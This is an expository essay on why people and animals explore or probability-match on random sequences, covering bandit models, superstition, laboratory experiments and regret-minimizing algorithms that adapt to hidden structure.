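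The agent that learned the structure predicted people's choices better than an agent that assumed independence, an agent that assumed coupling, and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's value and explores at random. Q-learning did worse even though the researchers fitted its five parameters to each person separately, while the structure-learning agent had only a starting belief that the data soon outweighed. People picked the better machine more often as belief in coupling rose and less often as it fell. This pattern matched the agent's closely in the coupled room and less closely in the independent one.

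The most informative choices were those where both fixed agents preferred one machine and the structure-learning agent preferred the other. These came early in a room, when there was most to learn about its structure, and people nearly always chose the machine the structure-learning agent preferred. That agent also predicted most of the choices that look like too little exploration if one assumes the machines are independent, but it did poorly on those that look like too much. None of the models predicted 9.4% of the choices, in which people stuck with the worse machine despite the evidence. Acuña and Schrater suggest that these people may have forgotten some results or suspected that the odds were changing.

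The experiment is good evidence that people adjust how much they explore to the structure they find, but weaker evidence that they do so by Bayesian calculation. It had only sixteen volunteers, and the comparison didn't include simple habits such as staying after a win and switching after a loss, which the researchers note can resemble belief in coupling early on. The screen also kept count for the volunteers, which most environments don't do.

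*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) gives a general condition under which an agent can do without exploration. A greedy agent, which always takes the option that looks best so far, ends up on a best option if knowing the true payoff of any worse option would be enough to show that it is worse. Coupled machines meet this condition, because a machine that pays 40% of the time must have a partner that pays 60%. The two decks don't, because a player who knows that the first pays 70% still can't tell whether the second pays 80%. If the condition fails, the greedy agent can keep losing reward at a constant rate forever. When it holds, the problem is so easy that almost any sensible algorithm succeeds, so the greedy agent's success is little reason to make a habit of never exploring.

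### Patterns in the agent's own actions

In the cases so far, the agent's choices have affected what it sees but not what happens. If outcomes depend on the agent's earlier actions, an agent that always does the same thing will learn nothing about that dependence, however long it watches.

Suppose two feeding places refill at random. On each turn, food appears at place A with probability 0.7 and at place B with probability 0.3, unless food is already there, and it stays until an animal collects it. An animal that always goes to A finds food on 70% of visits, while B almost certainly has food waiting after many turns. An animal that visits B on every fifth turn and A on the others finds food on 83% of its visits to B (1 − 0.7⁵). At A, it finds food on 91% of the visits that directly follow a trip to B and on 70% of the rest. Overall, it finds food on 77% of its visits.

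| Routine | Turns with food |
|---|---|
| Always A | 70% |
| A and B in turn | 71% |
| B every third turn | 76% |
| B every fifth turn | 77% |
| Always B | 30% |

An animal that visits only A cannot learn that B refills. A single visit to B after a long absence would mislead it, because B would almost always have food then, but an animal that moved there for good would find food on only 30% of its visits. To discover the pattern, the animal has to visit B after both short and long gaps and compare the results. *Behavioural Correlate of Choice Confidence in a Discrete Trial Paradigm* notes that when uncollected rewards stay available in this way, the best behaviour is close to matching. Acuña and Schrater note that someone unsure whether rewards refill could reasonably behave anywhere between maximizing and probability matching.

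Matching does not always work well when rewards depend on past actions. In a task from *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?* (Sakai and Fukai, 2008), the payoff of each choice depends on that choice and the one before it. An agent that matched, dividing its choices in proportion to the reward from each option, earned 0.25 per choice, while the best fixed division earned 0.45. An agent can't tell whether matching works well in its environment without varying its choices.

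Varying one's actions can be expensive. Suppose an experimenter deals from the independent 70% deck until the player makes one particular run of ten guesses, then deals only blue cards. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible runs, and the shortest sequence that contains them all has 1,033 guesses, about half of them red. Compared with always betting blue, trying the whole sequence loses an average of 0.2 correct predictions per card, or about 207 in all, worth more than $10. If the rule certainly exists, the player needs about 690 more cards to earn that back. If the rule has only a 1% chance of existing, the player needs about 69,000 cards to break even on average. A player who always bets blue and takes careful private notes would lose nothing but would never find the rule.

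The same applies to an opponent who responds to the player's choices, like the imitator that Schulze and colleagues programmed. A player who always says blue sees the opponent nearly always say blue, and can't tell whether the opponent is imitating or has worked out that blue is the better bet.

### How optimal learning can produce superstition

An agent can also believe that its actions matter when they don't. In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner gave hungry pigeons food at regular intervals, regardless of what they did. One bird began turning anticlockwise two or three times between feedings, and another repeatedly thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage. Skinner called this superstition and, according to *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response-independent schedules*, thought the food reinforced whatever the bird had been doing just before it arrived.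 A bird that turns before every feeding also never sees that the food would have come anyway.

In 2011, the biologists Kevin Abbott and Thomas Sherratt treated superstition as a two-armed bandit problem. An individual chooses optimally between an option whose payoff it knows and one whose payoff it doesn't. They call the individual superstitious if it picks the less profitable option. According to the abstract reprinted with Mills (2011), in *Evolutionary reasons for believing in luck*, superstition is more likely when its drawbacks are small relative to its perceived benefits and when the individual already leans towards believing it.

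The Gittins index shows how this can happen. Suppose a salesman always carries a lucky charm and closes a deal on 70% of days. Carrying the charm is a nuisance equivalent to losing 2% of a deal, so each day with it is worth 0.68 deals. The charm does nothing, but he has never gone without it, and he treats every success rate without it as equally likely. He also has a 10% chance each day of leaving the job. Going without the charm then has an index of 0.70, which is higher than 0.68, so he leaves it at home. If he fails on the first day, which happens 30% of the time, the index drops to 0.50 and he carries the charm for the rest of his career. He also goes back to it for good if he succeeds on the first day and fails on the second, which happens 21% of the time. After two days, there is therefore a 51% chance that the best possible policy has him carrying a useless charm permanently.

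If carrying the charm were a nuisance equal to losing 25% of a deal, a day with it would be worth only 0.45. One failure without it would no longer send him back to it. Two in a row would, but that would happen only 9% of the time. His prior matters even more. If he began as pessimistic about going without the charm as he would be after two failed attempts, the index would be 0.38, and he would never try going without it.

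More experience can make superstition more or less likely, depending on the individual's prior, according to Abbott and Sherratt's abstract. Katatrepsis' *Evolution of superstition* (2011), a blog post by a colleague of theirs, reports more simply that individuals with more time to test their options are less likely to form superstitions. Mills explains that more trials tend to end a believer's superstition, but may give a doubter enough lucky experiences to start believing. This fits the bandit account, because a longer game raises the index of whatever the individual hasn't tried. The untried option is going without the charm for a believer and using it for a doubter.

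*The evolution of superstitious and superstition-like behaviour* (2009), by Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko, presents a simpler model. Natural selection can favour treating one event as the cause of another, even if this is usually a mistake, when the occasional correct response brings a large enough benefit. A mouse that hears a rustle can dive underground or stay. If diving uses one unit of energy and staying near a cat loses 500, the mouse should dive whenever the chance of a cat exceeds 1 in 500, even though it may be wrong 499 times out of 500. The mouse is often wrong about the rustle, but it knows the odds, so it does not end up with the less profitable habit as the salesman does. Abbott and Sherratt's individual has to learn the odds by acting, so an error can persist once it stops getting the evidence that would correct it.

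Societies can get stuck in a similar way. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* describes players who have little incentive to experiment and so remain ignorant of what they never try. In *Superstition and rational learning*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) argue that some superstitions can survive this way even among patient people who learn rationally. Their example is the Code of Hammurabi, which required an accused person to survive in a river to prove their innocence. A belief that lightning strikes the guilty wouldn't last, because anyone who committed a crime would discover it was false. But people would discover that the river drowns the innocent as readily as the guilty only if they departed from their usual conduct more than once, for example by committing a crime and then accusing someone they know didn't do it.

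One objection to these models is that the modeller chooses the inputs that produce the result. In the salesman's case, changing the prior and the cost raises the chance of superstition from 9% after two days to certainty, and the model doesn't explain where the prior came from. *Evolution of the obvious* makes a related objection to Foster and Kokko's model, that even if optimal behaviour can produce superstition, it doesn't follow that it did. It adds that superstitions change the world people live in, and so change the payoffs that the model keeps fixed.

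The models predict that superstitions that are easy to keep up should be more common than burdensome ones, and Katatrepsis points out that people carry a lucky rabbit's foot but seldom a lucky ball and chain. But any theory in which people dislike burdens would predict the same. The psychologist Peter Killeen offered Mills a simpler explanation, that people knock on wood because they like the feeling of control it gives them. He had shown in 1977 that pigeons can judge whether a result came from their own actions about as well as people can, which suggests that Skinner's birds lacked information more than ability. Varying the length of the game would be a sharper test of Abbott and Sherratt's account. If they are right, extra trials should make believers less superstitious and some doubters more so, while Killeen's explanation gives no obvious reason for the two groups to move in opposite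 directions.

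## What experiments show about people who search random sequences

Watching for patterns takes only attention, so a player in the card task can do it while always betting on blue. People in experiments rarely play this way. They keep placing some bets on red, and psychologists have long argued about whether they do so because they are looking for a pattern. People who match lose the same amount whether they are searching or have a mistaken idea of how to guess, but those who are searching at least have a chance of finding something.

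### How much of the loss comes from searching

Feher da Silva and colleagues gave 84 young adults in São Paulo 300 rounds of essentially the card task. A ball appeared on the left or right of a screen, on one side 70% of the time, and a correct prediction earned a point or five cents. The researchers told participants nothing about how the computer chose the side. Participants had full feedback because they all saw where the ball landed.

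People guessed evenly at the start but soon began to favor the common side. Over the last 100 rounds they chose it 77% of the time on average. At that rate, 61% of predictions are correct, which is closer to the matcher's 58% than to the maximizer's 70%.

To separate the possible causes, the researchers fitted a learning model to these choices. In the model, a person keeps a score for each side and adds a point to a side whenever the ball lands there. Someone who searches for patterns keeps separate scores for each sequence of recent outcomes, such as one pair for rounds that follow a left and another for rounds that follow a right. Forgetting shrinks every score a little on each round. Recency also shrinks the scores the person has just used, so that new outcomes count for more than old ones. The person sometimes picks the side with the lower score, which the researchers call exploration.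 The chance of choosing the common side is 1 / (1 + e^(−θD)), where D is its lead in points and θ measures how closely the choices follow the scores.

At the typical values, a person keeps 99% of a score after forgetting and 96% of what is left after recency, so the score shrinks by about 5% per round. If this person ignores the order of outcomes, the common side gains 0.4 points per round on the other. Its lead stops growing at about 8 points, where the 5% loss cancels the gain. With θ at its typical value of 0.23, the person then chooses the common side 86% of the time.

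If the person keeps separate scores for each run of two outcomes, the scores for two rare outcomes in a row can grow only on the 9% of rounds that follow that run. They fade on all other rounds, so the common side's lead in those scores averages less than 3 points. As a result, the person chooses the common side only about 65% of the time after two rare outcomes. Searching for patterns therefore does lasting harm only when combined with forgetting. A searcher who forgot nothing would take longer to learn, but would end up choosing the common side as often as someone who ignored the order. Recency would still keep both from maximizing.

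An estimated 85% of people searched for patterns, meaning they tracked at least the last outcome (95% interval 76% to 94%). Nearly all of them tracked only one or two outcomes. The model behind these estimates predicted the choices of people left out of the fitting better than a simpler version without pattern search.

Searching nevertheless explained little of the loss. The researchers simulated people like their participants with one habit removed at a time.

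| Habit removed | Choices of the common side, last 100 rounds | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 60% |
| Pattern search | 82% | 63% |
| Recency | 89% | 66% |
| Exploration | 94% | 68% |

The result depends on what counts as searching. In the model, searching means only learning which outcome tends to follow the last few. Somebody who suspects that every seventh ball lands on the left, and bets on it, counts as exploring rather than searching. Feher da Silva and colleagues acknowledge this, and use "exploration" for whatever the other habits don't explain. The table therefore shows that people lost little by tracking recent outcomes, but not how much they lost by betting on hunches.

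The figures also describe the group better than they describe any individual. The researchers simulated 10,000 people with known habits and found that 300 choices give very little information about one person's habits if that person explores as much as the participants did.

One rival explanation is that people stay with a choice that has just won and switch after a loss. In the last 100 rounds, people predicted the side where the ball had just landed 65% of the time. That is only four points more than the 61% expected from someone who chose the common side 77% of the time regardless of the last outcome (0.7 × 0.77 + 0.3 × 0.23). The researchers' model of pattern search predicts a gap of about the same size.

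Plonsky and colleagues gave search a much larger role, proposing that people look for long patterns and so base each choice on the few earlier occasions that resemble the present one. Relying on such small samples leads to something like probability matching. For example, a player who bets on whichever colour was more common in the last three cards says blue 78% of the time on a 70% blue deck. To reproduce their data, Plonsky and colleagues had to assume that people track the last 14 outcomes, far more than the four or so items that working memory is thought to hold.

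They also noted that after a rare loss, people chose the risky option more often for several rounds and then less often, which is what long searches would produce. Participants in São Paulo showed a similar dip on the fourth round after a rare outcome, but only during the first 100 rounds. Feher da Silva and colleagues suggest that people simply felt a rare outcome was due, since an event with a 30% chance happens about once every three or four rounds.

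### Matching without a sequence to search

Koehler and James describe a process they call expectation matching. If a die has seven green faces and three red ones, most people immediately expect seven greens and three reds in ten rolls. That expectation is correct, but people also use it to answer a different question, how to bet, and so they guess green seven times and red three times. On this account, people can guess this way without looking for a pattern.

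Koehler and James (2009), in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, tested this by withholding the sequence from some participants. They told 120 students that a computer was drawing marbles from a bag. Half of the students watched 40 draws one at a time, and the others learned only that 30 marbles had been green and 10 red. All of them then predicted 20 more draws, earning 50 cents for each correct guess. Half guessed draw by draw, without seeing the results, and half stated only how many times they would guess each colour. Students who received totals and answered in totals could not look for a pattern in the draws or use one in their guesses.

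Matching was about equally common in all four conditions. Among the 102 students whose data the researchers kept, 46 matched exactly and 14 maximized. In a second study with 123 students and imaginary money, 46 matched and 11 maximized. More than half of the exact matchers in that study were in the condition that used only totals.

When the researchers later described both strategies, 18 of the 46 matchers in the first study ranked maximizing as the better earner, but only one of the 14 maximizers ranked matching higher. Many matchers had apparently never thought of always guessing green, which fits Yudkowsky's suspicion that the all-blue strategy doesn't occur to many players.

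These experiments show that people can match without searching for a pattern, but they don't rule out searching in the card task, because the students knew the marbles came from a bag and saw no results while they guessed. With around 25 students in each condition, the first study could also have missed a modest effect.

Koehler and James's 2014 review describes another test of expectation matching, in which people predicted the outcomes of ten games, each with a 70% favourite. Some played the same game ten times, while others played ten different ones, such as spinning a wheel, rolling a die and drawing a ball. Of those who played the repeated game, 38% matched exactly and 44% maximized, compared with 3% and 70% of those who played different games. The odds were the same for both groups, but ten unrelated games don't prompt people to expect seven of one outcome and three of another.

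Pattern search could also explain this result, since ten unrelated games offer no common order to look for. Another experiment is harder to explain that way. Everyone bet on the same ten rolls of the same die, but first some people answered how many times each colour would come up, and others answered which colour was more likely on any one roll. Those who had thought about the whole series matched more and maximized less. Both groups had the same opportunity to find patterns, so the difference must come from how they thought about the bets.

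Several findings suggest that maximizing takes reflection. In a task where people guessed which of two cups hid a coin, those who scored higher on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers guessed the likelier cup more often (a correlation of 0.40). Kogler and Kühberger found that 15% of people maximized when told the task was like a lottery, and 43% did when told it was a test of statistical competence and asked to reconsider their answers.

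But people who have read the odds may reason differently from people who learn them by playing. DiBerardino and Anderson (2025), in *Explaining Human Choice Probabilities with Simple Vector Representations*, combined known odds with repeated play. In three experiments, 281 students played hide-and-seek on a computer against a simulated child. Each room of a cartoon house displayed the percentage of rounds in which the child would choose it, and the students knew these percentages were fixed. They alternated between ten rounds of looking for the child and ten of hiding, until they had played 100 of each.

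If an opponent picks one of two rooms 70% of the time and the other 30%, a seeker does best by always looking in the 70% room and a hider by always using the 30% room. Either strategy succeeds 70% of the time. When seeking, many students instead matched, looking in the 70% room about 70% of the time, even though they already knew the odds. When hiding, some used the 70% room about 30% of the time, which the researchers call antimatching.

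In the first experiment, students with five rooms came closer to the best strategy when hiding than when seeking, but students with two rooms did not. The second experiment found little difference, and the third, with three to seven rooms, again generally found better choices in hiding. DiBerardino and Anderson suggest that people assume it is worse to be found than to fail to find someone, but they didn't vary the stakes, so this is still a guess. They also call matching "exploration", but the percentages were on the screen, so students could explore only the order of the child's choices, and the experiments don't show whether any of them did.

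### When searching becomes harder

If people match because they are searching for patterns, they should match less when searching takes more effort. Saldana and colleagues tested this by adding a third option. On each round, people chose one of two or three shapes and earned money if they picked the right one. The best shape paid 70% of the time. With two shapes, the other paid 30%, and with three, the others paid 15% each. The researchers registered their predictions in advance and counted someone as a maximizer if at least 94% of their last 60 choices went to the best shape.

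| Rounds played | Maximizers with two shapes | Maximizers with three shapes |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 5 of 20 people | 12 of 20 people |
| 480 | 13 of 39 people | 26 of 39 people |

Overall, 31% of people maximized with two shapes and 64% with three. Doubling the length of the game made little difference. Saldana and colleagues conclude that when people have more possible patterns to keep in mind, they give up the search sooner and fall back on maximizing, which is easier.

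Matching also earns less with three shapes, where it is right 53.5% of the time instead of 58%. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers ran another version in which anyone who guessed wrong could click on the correct shape and still collect the reward. A wrong guess now meant only an extra click, but people behaved as before, so money is an unlikely explanation. This version also rules out the possibility that people with three shapes maximized because after a wrong guess they couldn't tell which of the other two had been right.

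The study did not measure searching directly, however. Expectation matching might also be harder with three shapes, since people must track more proportions. Adding rooms had the opposite effect in hide-and-seek, where students who were hiding used the safest room less often as the number of rooms rose. Those students could read the odds off the screen, and with more rooms they were less likely to be found anyway. Adding options evidently changes more than how hard it is to find a pattern.

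Saldana and colleagues gave the same tasks to Guinea baboons, which used touch screens to earn wheat pellets. The baboons began with something like matching, but by the second block of 240 rounds they had switched to maximizing, whether there were two shapes or three. In the last block, all the baboons maximized. But when the researchers let them correct their errors and still get the pellet, only 2 of 13 maximized. Most of the others kept touching the same place on the screen, whatever shape appeared there.

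The baboons played 2,400 rounds in each condition, far more than the people did. Over the first 480 rounds, the estimated gap between the two species on the two-shape task was only marginally significant (p = 0.055), although the baboons improved faster. The baboons' results do show that an animal can learn to maximize without understanding probability, because choosing the common shape is rewarded more often and the habit of choosing it grows stronger.

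Koehler and James think the same process works slowly in people. In one experiment they review, people saw the exact odds before they started. Those who then received feedback on their guesses drifted further towards maximizing than those who didn't, although the feedback contained no new information about the odds. According to the review, which cites a 1966 experiment by Amos Tversky and Ward Edwards, feedback improves people's play only when it follows their own prediction, not when they merely watch. An ideal player in the card task learns as much from watching as from betting, but people seem to learn less from watching.

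People can take hundreds of rounds to settle on always predicting the more likely outcome. In an experiment by Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy, people learned after every 50 rounds how many predictions they had got right and how many an optimal strategy would have got right. After 300 rounds, 6 of 16 people had predicted the more likely outcome for at least 50 rounds in a row. In a version with 1,800 rounds, 8 of 12 did so.

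Researchers have also tried to interrupt the search by giving people a second task to do while they guess. Wolford and colleagues found that this reduced matching, as expected if matching depends on an effortful search, but Otto and colleagues found no difference. Koehler and James point out that even a clear result would be ambiguous. Deciding to guess red 30% of the time may be easy, but doing it requires a running count, which pressing the same button every time does not. A second task could therefore reduce matching by disrupting the count rather than a search for patterns.

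### What people believe about the source

A player who believes the cards are random has no reason to search for patterns, so several studies varied how random a sequence seemed. People maximize more when the experimenter stresses that the outcomes are random. They also maximize more when the sequence alternates between the two outcomes more often than a random sequence would, which makes it look more random to them.

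Koehler and James regard this as the best evidence that searching causes matching, because the researchers controlled what people saw. But they also suggest that matching could lead to the search. Someone who has decided to guess seven greens and three reds has to put them in some order, and may look for patterns to choose one. If no pattern appears, the person may reconsider the plan and think of maximizing. Koehler and James admit that they made up this explanation to fit the results and that it would need to be tested.

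People can also believe in a pattern with very little reason. In a 1969 experiment by Yellott, every prediction in the final block counted as correct, whatever the person chose. Many participants then reported that they had finally found the pattern.

Most studies ask people what they were thinking only after the task is over. In *Maximizing as satisficing*, Schulze, Gaissmaier and Newell recorded people's reasoning during the task by having 27 groups of three discuss their choices. Another 81 people did the task alone for comparison. Everyone predicted whether a square would appear above or below a cross, 576 times, and earned two cents for each correct answer. In one half of the task, the outcomes were independent and one position came up 67% of the time. In the other half, a sequence of 12 outcomes repeated 24 times. Some people had the random half first and others the patterned half,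 and nobody knew whether there was a pattern.

The groups made 18,007 statements, about a third of which concerned strategy. All but two groups raised the possibility of a pattern, and every group analysed the outcomes in search of one. Some also wondered whether the computer was reacting to their choices, and one participant said, "I think one of us is a mole." In 19 groups, somebody committed the gambler's fallacy, the belief that an outcome becomes more likely because it hasn't happened for a while.

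How much a group talked about randomness was almost unrelated to how often it chose the common position at the end of the random half. The correlation was −0.09 for the share of statements that called the process random and −0.03 for the share that said no pattern existed. The best predictor was the share of statements that accepted the losses that come with always choosing the common position, with a correlation of 0.71. One group member said they would give up the 40% they would lose.

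A sample of 27 groups is too small to rule out a moderate link between belief and choice, and the groups may have talked about accepting losses because they had already decided to maximize. But the result suggests that a player can call the cards random and still bet on red. To maximize, a player must also accept being wrong on the 30% of cards that are red.

### When there is a pattern to find

Matching looks like a poor strategy on a random sequence, but an experiment that uses only random sequences can't show whether it helps elsewhere. In *The smart potential behind probability matching*, Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008) gave people a random sequence, then switched to one with a pattern without telling them. Those who had matched in the random part were more likely to find the pattern than those who had maximized.

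Gaissmaier and Schooler conclude that there are at least two kinds of matchers. Some habitually stay with a choice after a win and switch after a loss. In one of the two experiments, these were people with a low working memory capacity. Others search for patterns and have a better chance of finding one. Gaissmaier and Schooler classified more than 30% of the people in one experiment, and more than half in the other, as following the simple habit. Feher da Silva and colleagues think no more than about 15% of their own participants could have been following it, because the rest took earlier outcomes into account in a way that doesn't fit this habit.

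This is the most direct evidence that the same people can match and search usefully, but it doesn't show that they had to bet on red to find the pattern. Koehler and James leave open whether people match because they search, and in their review they ask why someone couldn't maximize "while also keeping an eye out for patterns".

The study of group discussions used a similar design but had more mixed results. Schulze and colleagues divided people by how close they came to matching, and those closer to it did not find the pattern significantly more often (p = 0.137). The people and groups who did best in the patterned half had chosen the common position somewhat more often than matching implies, on 70% to 90% of the random rounds. Those who guessed evenly and those who always maximized did worse. This curved relationship accounted for about 9% of the differences in accuracy, so a person's play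 in the random half only weakly predicted whether they would find a pattern.

The groups showed that deciding early to maximize can lead people to miss a pattern. In the random half, they chose the common position as often as the best of three people playing alone. By the end of the patterned half, 14 of the 27 groups had found the pattern, but seven (26%) were just choosing the common position. Five of those seven had played the random half first. The seven groups were getting 67% of their predictions right when they could have got them all.

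Groups that had talked more about how well maximizing paid did worse on the pattern (a correlation of −0.61). Schulze and colleagues distinguish two reasons to maximize. Some people conclude that nobody can beat a random process, while others suspect there is a pattern but judge that 67% is good enough. The second attitude may appeal especially to groups, since three people can easily agree to keep pressing the same key. It can also be reasonable if finding the pattern is too much work for the money. In this experiment, a perfect score in the patterned half would have added €1.92 to each person's earnings.

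The same numbers can be used to calculate when betting on hunches would have paid. Someone who matched throughout the random half and the first third of the patterned half would lose one correct prediction every nine rounds, or 85 cents over those 384 rounds. Finding the pattern at that point would earn one extra correct prediction every three rounds over the remaining 192, or €1.28. The search would therefore need about a two-thirds chance of success to break even, and only about half of the groups succeeded. Someone who watched for the pattern while always choosing the common position could win the same €1.28 without losing the 85 cents.

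People can learn longer patterns than their play on random sequences suggests. Gaissmaier and Schooler used the repeating pattern 001010001100. Feher da Silva and colleagues show that a player must remember the last five outcomes to predict it perfectly, but their own participants, who played on a random sequence, seemed to track no more than two. Several of the discussion groups agreed to memorise the sequence, and one proposed that each member remember ten outcomes. Perhaps people usually track the last couple of outcomes and search for longer patterns when they suspect there is one to find. The random task could not reveal this because it never rewarded a longer search.

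Schulze, Plonsky and Teodorescu (2023), in *Cognitive limitation or sophistication?*, examined the link between matching and finding patterns. People learned probabilities by guessing, chose between gambles whose payoffs they discovered by trying them, and played a gamble with a fixed pattern. They also took tests of intelligence, memory and thinking style. People who matched in random tasks were better at identifying real patterns. So were those who chose as if rare events were less likely than they are, and those who showed the rise and later dip after a rare outcome that Plonsky and colleagues had described. None of these tendencies was credibly linked to intelligence, memory or thinking style.

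That result seems to conflict with the cups task, where people who resisted tempting wrong answers matched less. Both findings could hold if people match for different reasons in the two settings. In the cups task, people knew the odds and made all their guesses before seeing any results, so expectation matching is the more likely cause. In the tasks of Schulze and colleagues, people learned from experience, so they had a sequence to search for patterns. But the evidence from the learning tasks is correlational, and people who paid more attention might both react more to each outcome and find more patterns.

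### Could evolution have favoured matching?

Brennan and Lo, as summarised by Saldana and colleagues, propose a setting that involves no search and in which matching is the best policy. Suppose animals nest either in a valley or on a hill. In 70% of years only the valley nests survive, in the other 30% only the hill nests do, and each surviving nest produces three adults for the next year. A family line that always nests in the valley triples in good valley years but dies out in the first bad one. A line that puts 70% of its nests in the valley multiplies by 2.1 in good valley years and by 0.9 in the others. In the long run it grows by about 63% a year (2.1^0.7 × 0.9^0.3 = 1.63), and no other split grows faster.

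Saldana and colleagues doubt that this explains the experiments. A wrong guess in the laboratory costs one person a few cents and never threatens to wipe out a population. The argument also doesn't explain why people maximize more with three options than with two, or why baboons maximize when people don't.

Feher da Silva and Baldo explored the idea that matching is a side effect of being good at finding patterns. They simulated populations of 100 artificial animals, each controlled by a small neural network. The animals had to predict a sequence of 2,916 digits made by repeating a string of 3 to 729 digits, two-thirds of them 1s. The better an animal predicted, the more likely it was to pass on its settings, with small random changes. The researchers ran 144 separate simulations of 1,000 generations each, half with four hidden neurons per animal and half with eight.

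Animals with larger networks and short strings learned to predict nearly every digit. When the string was too long for the network, the animals evolved to predict 1 almost every time and were right about 67% of the time. The researchers then shuffled the digits, which left no pattern to find. The animals that always predicted 1 were still right 67% of the time. Those that had learned a pattern predicted 1 for about two-thirds of the digits and were right only about 56% of the time, as a probability matcher would be.

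The simulation shows that selection for predicting patterns can produce matching as a by-product. It is weaker evidence about how people search, because each animal was an expert in a single string, while people can look for many kinds of pattern. Feher da Silva and Baldo also point out that their animals evolved in a world where every sequence had a pattern, so nothing rewarded an animal for recognising a random sequence.

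The break-even formula for a perfect rule implies that if more than a quarter of sequences had a pattern and the rest were random, an animal that learned patterns but matched on random sequences would beat one that always predicted 1. An animal that learned patterns and switched to always predicting 1 when it found none would do better than either. The simulation did not test whether selection would produce such an animal.

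## Algorithms that do not know how much structure there is

Learning theorists have tried to design a single algorithm that works well whether or not there are patterns to find, without assuming anything about how common patterns are. When there are none, it should be guaranteed to do about as well as a simple learner that plays the odds, and when there are some, about as well as a more complex learner that can find them. This is very nearly possible with full feedback. With partial feedback, it depends on whether the algorithm can check for patterns without choosing options that look bad.

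### Regret

Without a prior to average over, theorists measure an algorithm by its regret, which is the reward it loses relative to the best policy in a stated comparison set. On the original streaky deck, a player who always says blue gets about 700 cards in a thousand right. This player has no regret compared with the two policies that always name one colour. Compared with rules that may use the previous card, the regret is about 180, because naming the previous colour gets 880 right. Low regret therefore means only that no policy in the comparison set would have done much better.

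With K options, T rounds and partial feedback, the best algorithms have a regret of about √(KT) in the worst case. If one option is better than the rest by a margin g, an agent needs around 1/g² tries of each option to detect it, or K/g² rounds in total. When g is about √(K/T), this takes about all T rounds, and the agent loses up to g on most of them, for a total of about √(KT). With ten options and a million rounds, that is about 3,200 rewards, or 0.3% of a reward per round. Larger margins are easier to detect, so if the margin stays fixed as T grows, regret need only grow with the logarithm of T.

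The agent often sees some context before it chooses, such as a patient's age and weight. In a linear model, the payoff of each option is a weighted sum of d features of the context. *Model selection for contextual bandits* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and Luo, 2019) gives √(dT) as the best possible regret over T rounds for such a model when there are only a few options. Over a million rounds, that is about 3,200 for ten features and 32,000 for a thousand, even if only ten of the thousand matter. An agent that ignores the context avoids this regret, but if the context matters, its regret grows in proportion to T. An ideal algorithm would incur regret only for the features that matter, without being told which they are.

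When statisticians fit models to a fixed data set, standard methods adapt to the right complexity with only a logarithmic increase in the data they need, according to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025).

### When the agent sees every outcome

Muthukumar, Ray and colleagues (2018), in *Best of many worlds*, designed an algorithm for prediction tasks like the card game. It considers every rule that predicts a colour for each possible sequence of the last few cards. Two rules use no earlier cards (always blue and always red), four use at most the previous card, and 256 use at most the last three. The researchers call these rules tree experts because each can be drawn as a tree that branches on each earlier card.

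The algorithm gives every rule a weight and multiplies that weight by e^(−η), where η is the learning rate, each time the rule is wrong. It predicts blue with a probability equal to the share of the total weight on rules that predict blue. Unlike a Bayes factor, this update uses only the number of mistakes, so it doesn't assume that any probability distribution generated the cards.

The starting weights favour simple rules, so always saying blue starts with about 4.8 times the weight of naming the previous colour. If η is 0.5, then over 50 cards from the streaky deck, always saying blue makes about 15 mistakes and naming the previous colour makes about 6. Those nine fewer mistakes multiply the second rule's weight relative to the first by e^4.5, or about 90, so it ends with about 19 times the weight of the first. Over 50 independent cards, always saying blue still makes about 15 mistakes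 but naming the previous colour makes about 21, so always saying blue ends with about 96 times the weight.

A high learning rate makes the algorithm follow the leading rule quickly, which works well when a steady process generates the cards. But an opponent who knew the algorithm could exploit this by turning up whichever colour it was about to reject. The algorithm of Muthukumar and colleagues starts with a high rate and lowers it as the loss from being unsure which rule to follow accumulates. If one rule soon takes a clear lead, this loss stops growing, so the rate stays high and the guesses become nearly constant for each context. If the leading rule keeps changing, the rate keeps falling and the guesses stay mixed.

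Muthukumar and colleagues prove a limit on the algorithm's regret that holds for any sequence, including one an opponent chose. For a game of 1,000 cards, their formula gives these figures:

| Earlier cards a rule may use | Number of rules | Share of the starting weight | Most the algorithm can lose to the best such rule, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 61% | 40 correct predictions |
| 1 | 4 | 31% | 69 |
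| 2 | 16 | 8% | 127 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.5% | 244 |

On the independent deck, the algorithm therefore ends up at most $2 behind a player who always says blue, while a matcher ends up $6 behind. On the streaky deck, naming the previous colour gets 180 more cards right than always saying blue. The algorithm gets at most 69 fewer right than naming the previous colour, so it still beats always saying blue by at least 111 cards.

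These limits grow with the square root of the number of cards. The regret stops growing if the probability of each outcome depends only on the last d symbols and one outcome is more likely than the other in every context. The proof of this result assumes that contexts are independent from one round to the next, but overlapping runs of cards are not independent.

One simulation was in effect the card task, with 1,500 independent draws that came up one way 70% of the time. The algorithm could consider contexts of up to eight symbols, but it did almost as well as a player who knew that context was irrelevant and always bet on the outcome that had been more common so far. A version that gave all the rules equal starting weights did much worse because it kept finding patterns in noise. There are 256 possible contexts of eight symbols, so if they are equally common, each turns up only about six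 times in 1,500 rounds. After five cards in a given context, there is a 16% chance that most of them were red, the less common color.

Another simulation had real structure, with the outcome being a 1 with probability 80% if the last three symbols of the context contained an odd number of 1s, and 20% otherwise. The algorithm did nearly as well as one that knew in advance to use three symbols. With a memory of eight symbols there are about 10⁷⁷ rules, but the algorithm can handle them all with 511 pairs of tallies because the rules share contexts.

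### Checking whether context matters

With partial feedback, an agent can't score a rule on rounds when the rule would have chosen a different option from the agent. Chatterji, Muthukumar and Bartlett (2019) point out in *OSOM* that an algorithm may therefore rarely use a learner that did badly early on, and so never collect the data that would show the learner had become the better one.

Their own algorithm, OSOM (Optimistic Selection of Models), chooses between two models. In the simple one, each of K options has a fixed average payoff and the context is noise. In the complex one, the context adds a weighted sum of d features to each option's payoff, with the same weights for every option.

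OSOM first tries each option once. Then, in each round, it estimates the highest plausible payoff of each option, ignoring the context, and takes the option with the highest estimate. It also works out which option a learner that used the context would have chosen, and the highest payoff that learner could plausibly have expected. It keeps a running total of the difference between these payoffs and the rewards it received. If the total exceeds a threshold of about (√d + √K)√t after t rounds, OSOM switches permanently to the complex model. The threshold is roughly what a learner that used the context from the start would have lost while learning the weights.

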